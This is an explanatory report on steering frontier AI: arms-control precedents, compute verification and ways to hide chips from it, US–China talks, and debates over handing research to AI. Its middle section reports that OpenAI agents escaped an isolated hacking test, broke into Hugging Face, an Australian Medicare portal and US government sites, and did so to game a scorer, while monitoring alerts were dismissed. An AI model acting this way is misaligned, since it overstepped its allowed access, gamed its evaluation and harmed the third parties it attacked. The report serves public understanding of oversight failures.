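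None of this restrained the superpowers, which had more than 60,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s. Under a separate treaty signed in 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. It is a closer precedent for the United States and China than non-proliferation is, because no stronger state can impose limits on either of them.

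The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. The Soviet Union had helped to write it but was building up a secret weapons programme at about the same time. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Governments later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

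The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has worked best of the four. Governments agreed to cut the production of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the UN eventually joined. Members report their production each year and may not trade the chemicals with non-members. Rich countries help poorer ones pay to switch. The world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the protocol covers.

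Scientists detected one case of cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Producers | Can outsiders see the activity? | Substitutes | Gain from cheating | Did it hold? |
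|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | A small research field | Yes, once someone publishes | Other experiments | A few months' head start | Yes, for seven months |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Few sources of bomb material | Mostly | Protection by an ally | Large | Mostly |
| Biological weapons ban | Many possible laboratories | Hardly | Other weapons | Uncertain | The Soviet Union broke it from the start |
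| Montreal Protocol | Few large companies | Yes, in the atmosphere | Other chemicals | Small | Yes, with lapses |
| Frontier AI | Few companies | Partly | Existing models and narrow tools, for some uses | Possibly very large | No agreement yet |

AI has few producers for now, which makes joint restraint easier. Compliance would be only moderately easy to check, since a large data centre is easy to see but the work inside it isn't. Existing models are a partial substitute because they could keep serving most customers during a pause, but a government that wants a military advantage has no substitute for a more capable system. The gain from cheating seems larger for AI than for CFCs, and may be larger than for nuclear weapons.

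Nuclear non-proliferation has mostly held even though states could gain a lot by cheating, so a strong incentive to cheat needn't doom an agreement. The ban on biological weapons failed, and cheating was hardest to detect there. Two treaties are too few to show that ease of detection matters most, and the nuclear treaty also had powerful enforcers. But the comparison suggests that an AI agreement would depend heavily on inspection.

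### When cheating pays

The gain from cheating also depends on how dangerous AI is. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two sides each choose whether to spend 1 unit building a weapon. A side that builds alone takes the other's 10 units. If both build, each loses only the 1 unit it spent. In this game, building is the better choice whatever the other side does.

She then adds the possibility that building destroys everything. Call its probability p. If disaster strikes, both sides lose 10 units, and anyone who built has also lost the 1 unit that it cost. The choices are now worth:

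- If the other side holds back, building is worth 9(1 − p) − 11p, or 9 − 20p, and holding back is worth 0. Building pays only if p is below 45 per cent.
- If the other side builds, building is worth −1 − 10p, and holding back is worth −10. Building pays if p is below 90 per cent.

Grace's example sets p at 50 per cent. Each side then wants to do whatever the other does, so a believable assurance would be enough to keep both from building. Above 90 per cent, neither side should build. Below 45 per cent, the game is an ordinary arms race, and an agreement needs some way to detect cheating.

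Even then, imperfect inspection can deter cheating. Suppose that p is 20 per cent and that a side caught cheating loses its advantage because the other side starts building in time. Cheating is worth 5 units if it goes unnoticed and −3 if it is caught, so its expected value is negative if inspectors catch more than five cheats in eight. If both sides thought AI perfectly safe, inspectors would need to catch nine in ten.

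The payoffs are invented, so the exact percentages mean little. In practice, the outcome depends on what governments believe p to be, and Trump's remark in September that fear of AI was a hoax suggests that he thinks it is low.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網). After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the White House announced that the two countries would continue the dialogue under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to exchange views on risks and benefits. They would also set up a channel to contact each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*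 (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

Such a channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, the US government could call Beijing to explain that nobody had ordered an attack.

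The White House doesn't want its AI talks with China to go much further. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On 28 September China's foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

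Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for a dialogue there at which the two sides would share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, Reuters reports, he said that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

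These are very different promises. The first would apply to a drone choosing its target, while a general could satisfy the second by approving a whole campaign and leaving every later choice to machines. No written statement after the talks included either promise, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. A human could also be involved without deciding very much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

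Chinese accounts are more general. Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the understanding would extend that to other military operations, but neither government has published rules or a way to check them. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacks a way to check compliance, but it does have a signed text.

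It is also unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month. 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Abiri suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

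Relations had also worsened. On 1 December, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI through measures including its chip rules. The ministry also complained about sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

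### What the UN can decide

The UN bodies that Beijing prefers have no authority over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews research and reports on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, but its mandate bars it from telling governments what to do. The dialogue lets governments, companies and others compare their policies. Neither body deals with military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or limit a training run.

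The panel could still affect an agreement by changing what governments believe about the danger. Scientific assessments did this for the ozone layer, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times as the evidence accumulated. That would be harder with AI, because the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. VOA reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit the technology was "almost completely good", though he also said, "We have to be careful".

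### Checking a limit on training

An agreement to limit training would need inspectors who know where the chips are and what they are running. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into registered, monitored sites.

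This would halt development rather than slow it. In 2022 Google trained a language model using more than 10^24 operations, and California's definition of a frontier model starts at a hundred times that number. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take about five years to reach the 10^24 limit.

Inspectors would combine several kinds of evidence:

- **Declarations.** Each country would list its AI chips, their locations and its planned training runs. Inspectors could compare these lists with the sales records of Nvidia and the production records of TSMC.
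- **Inspections.** Visitors could count chips, check serial numbers, install seals and cameras, and interview staff. To check a declared run, they could also ask the developer to save copies of the model during training, then repeat a randomly chosen stretch and see whether the result matches.
- **Remote detection.** Satellites can spot large buildings and their cooling equipment. Electricity use, intercepted messages and unusual purchases can reveal more.

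The hardest part of checking compliance is finding out what a chip is doing without learning its owner's secrets. Neither the United States nor China would let the other's inspectors copy its best models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. States could use several of these at once, so that a cheat would have to evade them all.

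Many of these tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined government. Inspectors need a chip that still reports accurately after its owner has had years of unsupervised access to it, and a device that can distinguish training from ordinary use. Making that distinction has become harder as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers. Inspectors could start counting chips and visiting buildings much sooner.

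### Secret projects

A government might sign an agreement and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It could declare most of its chips and train a model on the rest. Each year, better algorithms would let it do more with the same undeclared chips. The table assumes that a secret project runs for six months and that the computing power needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, the past rate estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

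| Hidden H100s | Share of China's chips at the end of 2025 | Electricity | Largest six-month run | When it could match a model that takes 10^26 operations today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.016% | 0.2 megawatts | 10^24 operations | In about 4½ years |
| 1,600 | 0.16% | 2 megawatts | 10^25 operations | In just over 2 years |
| 16,000 | 1.6% | 21 megawatts | 10^26 operations | Now |

Today's records aren't good enough to stop this. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 restricted chips into China in 2024, over six times the number in the last row. Satellite images might reveal a new 21-megawatt site, but they would be unlikely to reveal 160 chips in an office building. An agreement would therefore need far better tracking of existing chips than any government has now, and even then it would provide safety for years rather than permanently.

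MIRI's low limit partly addresses this problem. A strict limit is easier to break than a loose one, but breaking it does less harm. A model secretly trained with ten times the permitted number of operations would still be well below California's threshold for a frontier model. The draft also bans research that would make dangerous training cheaper. If the ban worked, the dates in the last column would be later, though research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips. MIRI concedes that advances in AI could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

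Arms negotiators have long worked without perfect detection. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with Moscow for the United States, held that a treaty was verifiable if each side could detect an important breach in time to deny the other any benefit from it. A country with 16,000 hidden chips would gain a head start of some months, but its rival would have hundreds of thousands or millions of registered chips and could start using them again as soon as it discovered the breach. The case for accepting imperfect detection is much weaker if a few months are enough for AI systems to begin improving themselves rapidly, or if the secret model itself causes the disaster.

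Mistrust doesn't have to stop rival states from holding a technology back together. The United States and the Soviet Union thoroughly distrusted each other in 1987, so they insisted on inspecting each other's missile bases. But both governments believed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for their own country. The American and Chinese governments haven't shown that they see frontier AI that way, and without that belief neither has much reason to let inspectors into its data centres.

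The two rival governments could pay for research on inspection methods before they agree about the danger. A tested way to count chips or check a training run would take years to develop, and having one would not commit either government to a limit. They could also exchange lists of their largest data centres, which would reveal little because most are already visible in satellite images. Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on training, so the claim that the other would refuse one is a guess.

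## Do developers control their own systems?

Any limit on AI, whether a company sets it alone or two governments agree on it, assumes that developers can make their own systems keep to it. A company can own its models, have the money to train more and face no regulator, and still fail to control what its models do. It would then influence AI a great deal without steering it, because the results wouldn't be the ones it wanted. The problem gets worse if those systems also do the research that determines what their successors are like.

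Some loss of control is ordinary, since every large organisation has employees who do things their managers would forbid if they knew. For steering, it matters how soon the managers find out and what they can then do about it. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on both.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass a test of hacking skill, which they were supposed to take in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the intrusion to 11 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and the next day OpenAI linked it to the attack.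 OpenAI told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, the public.

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own systems were attacking another company, and the victim noticed first. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, about eight weeks before it made the connection, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July the security team opened an incident and made repairs, but the leaders responsible didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests then resumed.

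OpenAI had the means to intervene throughout, but it did not at first understand what was happening. Its own staff already had some of the information it needed. Once the company understood, it began stopping the tests on 19 July and later quarantined the internal research model that had done most of the damage.

The agents' reasons for attacking are also relevant to control. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to require proof of a proper solution, so they kept going. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded similar kinds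 of cheating. Developers shape their models largely through rewards, and here the rewards had strengthened behaviour that nobody at the company wanted.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the warnings missed in May and June.

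OpenAI got more encouraging results when it ran the same test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that developers control the products they sell much better than the models they test. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch another.

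OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. It has isolated its tests more strictly, written clearer rules about who can stop or restart a run, and begun training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. It also paused some of its training. Eventually it wants monitoring that can shut down a severe case without waiting for a person, which would be faster but would hand another decision to software.

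### Medicare and the American government sites

The delays were much longer in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September.

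| Incident | Start | Developer found out | Told those affected | Time to find out | Time to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 9 days | 1 day at most |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| US government sites | Summer | No public date | By 25 September | Unknown | Unknown |

For comparison, the European code of practice that OpenAI signed gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities after becoming aware of it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. The code covers reports to European authorities, and the Medicare breach may not have been serious enough to count. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's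 *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Still, OpenAI had already recorded the incident when the 29 days began, so it is hard to explain the delay by ignorance.

The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and ordered the portal's data moved to a better-protected platform.

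The American incidents did less harm. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents had reposted SEC information elsewhere online and had found developer keys at the Education Department. OpenAI warned the agencies, and within hours of the disclosure it announced its September pause in training. It isn't clear from press accounts when OpenAI discovered the activity or warned the agencies.

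Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce, an outside laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found new details on the open web and took them to OpenAI. Transluce also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department found no sign of any effect.

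By then OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations and expected its review to take months, as Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*. The company was learning in September what its systems had done in the spring and summer. In at least one case, though, it already knew. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts how OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and how company officials chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. OpenAI said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

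On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour. Employees can now flag a case for the company's safety teams to investigate. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI still decides what to tell the public.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, covered three organisations and evaluations going back to April.

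### How much AI research does AI do?

In these incidents people could eventually read the logs and work out what had happened. That gets harder as AI systems do more of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work.

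Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. A model might give another version of itself too much credit, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, because a rater that was equally generous in both months would still have found a steep rise. Even so, the share of work isn't the share of progress. Suppose Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumption, doubling the speed would require Claude to take over half the work. (The real effect could be larger if Claude also ran experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.)

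Public results up to September are consistent with a modest effect, since the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no sustained doubling of the pace. METR later estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its own pace, which suggests a larger effect, but the estimate covers only one company, and some of those gains may not have reached public models yet.

OpenAI is heading in the same direction and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used to run models to write code internally rose 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much OpenAI uses its models, not how good the resulting research is.

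### Is handing over control the plan?

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, argues that this aim can't be reconciled with human oversight. If everything goes to schedule, she writes, people will soon be reading AI-written reports on experiments that AI systems designed and ran, and there won't be enough human attention to check them. She imagines two years of work getting done in two weeks. If a laboratory's staff used to take a month to check that much work, and still checked at the same speed, they would fall further behind every two weeks unless AI systems did the checking too.

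Piper's title goes further than her evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic say that they plan to automate research, and both acknowledge the risks. Her claim that they will lose control is an inference, but a reasonable one, since a company that keeps the right to approve each new model has little control if it can't tell whether the report it bases its decision on is true.

Critics call the idea of letting AI systems take charge "handoverism", and leading figures at the laboratories reject it. In a post on the dispute, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed what the policy writer Dean Ball calls the "silent consensus" in its favour. Mowshowitz also quotes a long denial by Amodei, who says "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". Amodei distinguishes governing from particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he thinks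 more automation is often good. He considers AI research a harder case. He notes that Anthropic said in early November that it didn't think Claude could safely build successive frontier models by itself, with nobody properly supervising or understanding the work.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined in with an essay on 22 November. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams. He warned that people might lose control of self-improving systems and urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. He thought the whole industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to avoid a handover. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of this but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it slow down. This omission is serious because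 Wang runs the Meta division that is trying to build superintelligence.

These denials are good evidence of what the laboratories' leaders want, or at least of what they are willing to defend in public. Mowshowitz mostly accepts Amodei's denial as consistent with everything else Amodei has said. But he complains that no laboratory has worked out an alternative to a handover, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He argues that companies know people don't want a handover but offer only vague talk of doing something democratic.

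Mowshowitz's best example is a proposal by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. Barak wants people to keep control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Well-behaved systems would have to stay far enough ahead that badly behaved ones are too weak to endanger the world. Barak himself says that AI development isn't currently heading toward that outcome. His approach would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that he doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

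Mowshowitz's own answer is to not build superintelligent AI, because he thinks every other way of avoiding a handover is at least as bad or too unstable to last. That isn't a worked-out plan either, since it needs an agreement that rivals have not yet reached. But he is right that the laboratories' position has a gap, because they say people should make the important decisions while automating the work through which people come to understand those decisions.

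A handover could also happen without anyone planning it. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, writes that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but organisations that gave more of themselves over to AI have tended to succeed. This is Dafoe's mechanism operating inside companies. If each further delegation brings an advantage, firms that delegate less will lose ground, whatever their leaders think of the final result.

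### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and four colleagues, extends this argument to the whole of society. The agents in the OpenAI incidents did things their developer hadn't intended, but the paper describes how people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled and each advance was small.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because institutions need people to function. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Companies need workers and customers. Culture spreads through human minds, which limits how far it can drift from what people find tolerable. If AI systems come to do most of the work, fight the wars and produce the culture, institutions can do without people's cooperation,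 and a strike or mass resignation no longer does them much harm.

These losses could reinforce one another. Companies that employ few people could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. A government that drew most of its revenue from those companies would have reason to agree, and AI-made media could persuade voters that the arrangement was fair. People would still have the vote, but it would give them less influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could become effectively irreversible.

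The main reply is that obedient AI systems would work for ordinary people too. An honest and capable AI adviser can warn people that a policy will leave them powerless and help them organise against it. People would also begin with nearly all the world's property and, in democracies, all the votes. Jedlička's objection to scenarios in which nobody resists is partly persuasive here, since people would easily notice mass unemployment.

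However, good advice doesn't give people bargaining power. A worker whose labour nobody needs may understand the situation perfectly and still have nothing to withhold. The reply therefore depends on votes and property rights still giving people power when their labour no longer does.

States that depend on oil revenue offer an imperfect test of what happens when governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. Many of them are autocracies. Norway, which began finding its large offshore fields in 1969, has remained a democracy and saves much of the income in a public fund. It already had strong parties, courts and unions when the money arrived, and it still taxes its workers, so its government still needed them. The comparison suggests that people can keep institutions working in their interests if they secure their claims on new wealth early, while they can still exert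 pressure by striking.

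## How beliefs about who can steer shape political strategy

Dario Amodei and Bernie Sanders both say that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Amodei, who runs a company that builds it, asks Congress to slow the industry down, while Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence altogether. Sanders may be more frightened, but the two also disagree about whether a halt could work, as people with the same fears might. Amodei thinks it can't work while authoritarian states might carry on, whereas Sanders thinks the United States could persuade other countries to join.

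MIRI, whose draft treaty would ban all but fairly small training runs, changed its strategy but was no less worried about AI. For most of its history it did technical research on making superintelligent AI safe, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first. It had lost hope that the research would succeed in time, and public interest in AI after ChatGPT had made it a little more hopeful about governments.

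### Get to the front

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote in the email, which later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI put the idea more diplomatically in its founding announcement that December, saying that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that this meant competing, because advocating policy and safety wouldn't be enough unless it was also at the cutting edge of capabilities.

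OpenAI's founders believed that nobody could stop AI but that whoever led could change how it turned out. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, believed much the same. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company added that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers would need such systems to study them. In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on its builders' choices, so a careful company can make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company.

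Unfortunately, anyone can reason this way. Aguirre (2025) observes in *Keep the Future Human* that each company or country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power it seeks. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and Anthropic as a more careful alternative to OpenAI. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. In the race model, extra teams tend to shrink the leader's lead, which leaves the leader less room for caution.

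OpenAI anticipated this problem in its charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. No leading company has yet stood aside for another.

Amodei's answer is the Race to the Top, in which a company influences others by setting an example. He says in a footnote that this still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses that concession to argue that a company that can set an example from second place has less reason to push the frontier. The case for leading then depends on how much more influence a company gains by being first, and there is little evidence about that beyond Amodei's own experience.

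### One decisive act

A more drastic version of this strategy aims to end the race with a pivotal act, in which one laboratory stops everyone else from building unsafe AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, made the best-known case for one in *AGI Ruin* in 2022. He argued that once one laboratory can build AGI, others will soon be able to, and at least one of them will be careless. He preferred not to name the act itself, so he used the example of an AI that destroyed the world's graphics chips as a stand-in.

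This belief is unusual because it implies that nobody can steer AI today, but that one laboratory will be able to steer it completely for a few months.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised the idea the same year in an essay on "pivotal act" intentions, arguing that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory that intends to overpower everyone else gives other laboratories a reason to race and governments a reason to attack it. Its own employees also have to trust colleagues who are willing to impose their will on the world by force. Critch allows that the world may need a decisive change but denies that one laboratory must bring it about. He prefers a process in which many institutions take part openly and legitimately.

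Defenders of pivotal acts reply that such a process relies on governments to act quickly and competently, which they have rarely done about AI. That worry is reasonable, but it doesn't make a pivotal act workable, because a laboratory can still expect governments to defend themselves against it even if it can't count on them to regulate AI well.

### Make the state the driver

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that the American government should steer AI. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024, he predicted that it would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts into the project, and their best researchers would move to a secure site. He thought that no start-up could handle superintelligence, partly because companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies. If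 China stole the models, America would lose the lead that he wanted it to use for safety work. A lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would leave time to fix problems.

His argument has the same form as Anthropic's, with a country in place of the careful company, and rivals can respond to it in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argues that anyone who backs a Manhattan Project for AI is assuming that China will wait quietly while America builds a superweapon, when China might well sabotage the project instead.

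Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their strategy on the threat of sabotage and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bombing data centres. Since every state expects this, none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and making clear what would provoke an attack.

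On the view that sabotage would keep the peace, no state can steer AI, but each can stop the others from pulling ahead. This works only if governments can tell when a rival is about to do so. OpenAI needed nine days to work out that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. It could miss an algorithmic breakthrough or mistake an accident for an attack. Supporters can answer that states will spy on each other's AI projects anyway, so agreed warnings and limits would reduce the danger. This is a good argument for the warnings and limits, but it doesn't show that sabotage would keep the peace.

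By early December 2026 Washington had a voluntary accord and a Super Intelligence Force, but no publicly known project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted.

### Build a brake first

Some people think nobody can steer AI yet but somebody could build the means to do so. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

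The letter asked for the ability to slow AI development later, not for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign it whether or not they wanted one. This also limits what the signatures show, because an executive can support creating that ability and still oppose every proposal to use it.

Amodei had already become impatient with preparations of this kind. In June Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, Anthropic included, had concentrated on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls. These had seemed to be all that was possible, but they weren't enough. His essay of 30 November goes further and proposes five principles for a law on frontier companies, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

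1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or outsiders it licenses, would test the models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would have roughly the same access as employees.
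4. **A waiting period.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A regulator could extend the wait.
5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could stop a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

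The fourth principle does most to slow recursive self-improvement, but how much depends on how AI research works. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that self-improvement takes six more generations of models to finish, which he considers optimistic. If all work stopped during each wait, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, and the 14-day waits Anthropic is currently experimenting with would add 12 weeks. Using his group's forecasting model, Lifland estimates much shorter delays. He finds that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The difference is plausible, because researchers and older models would keep working during each wait.

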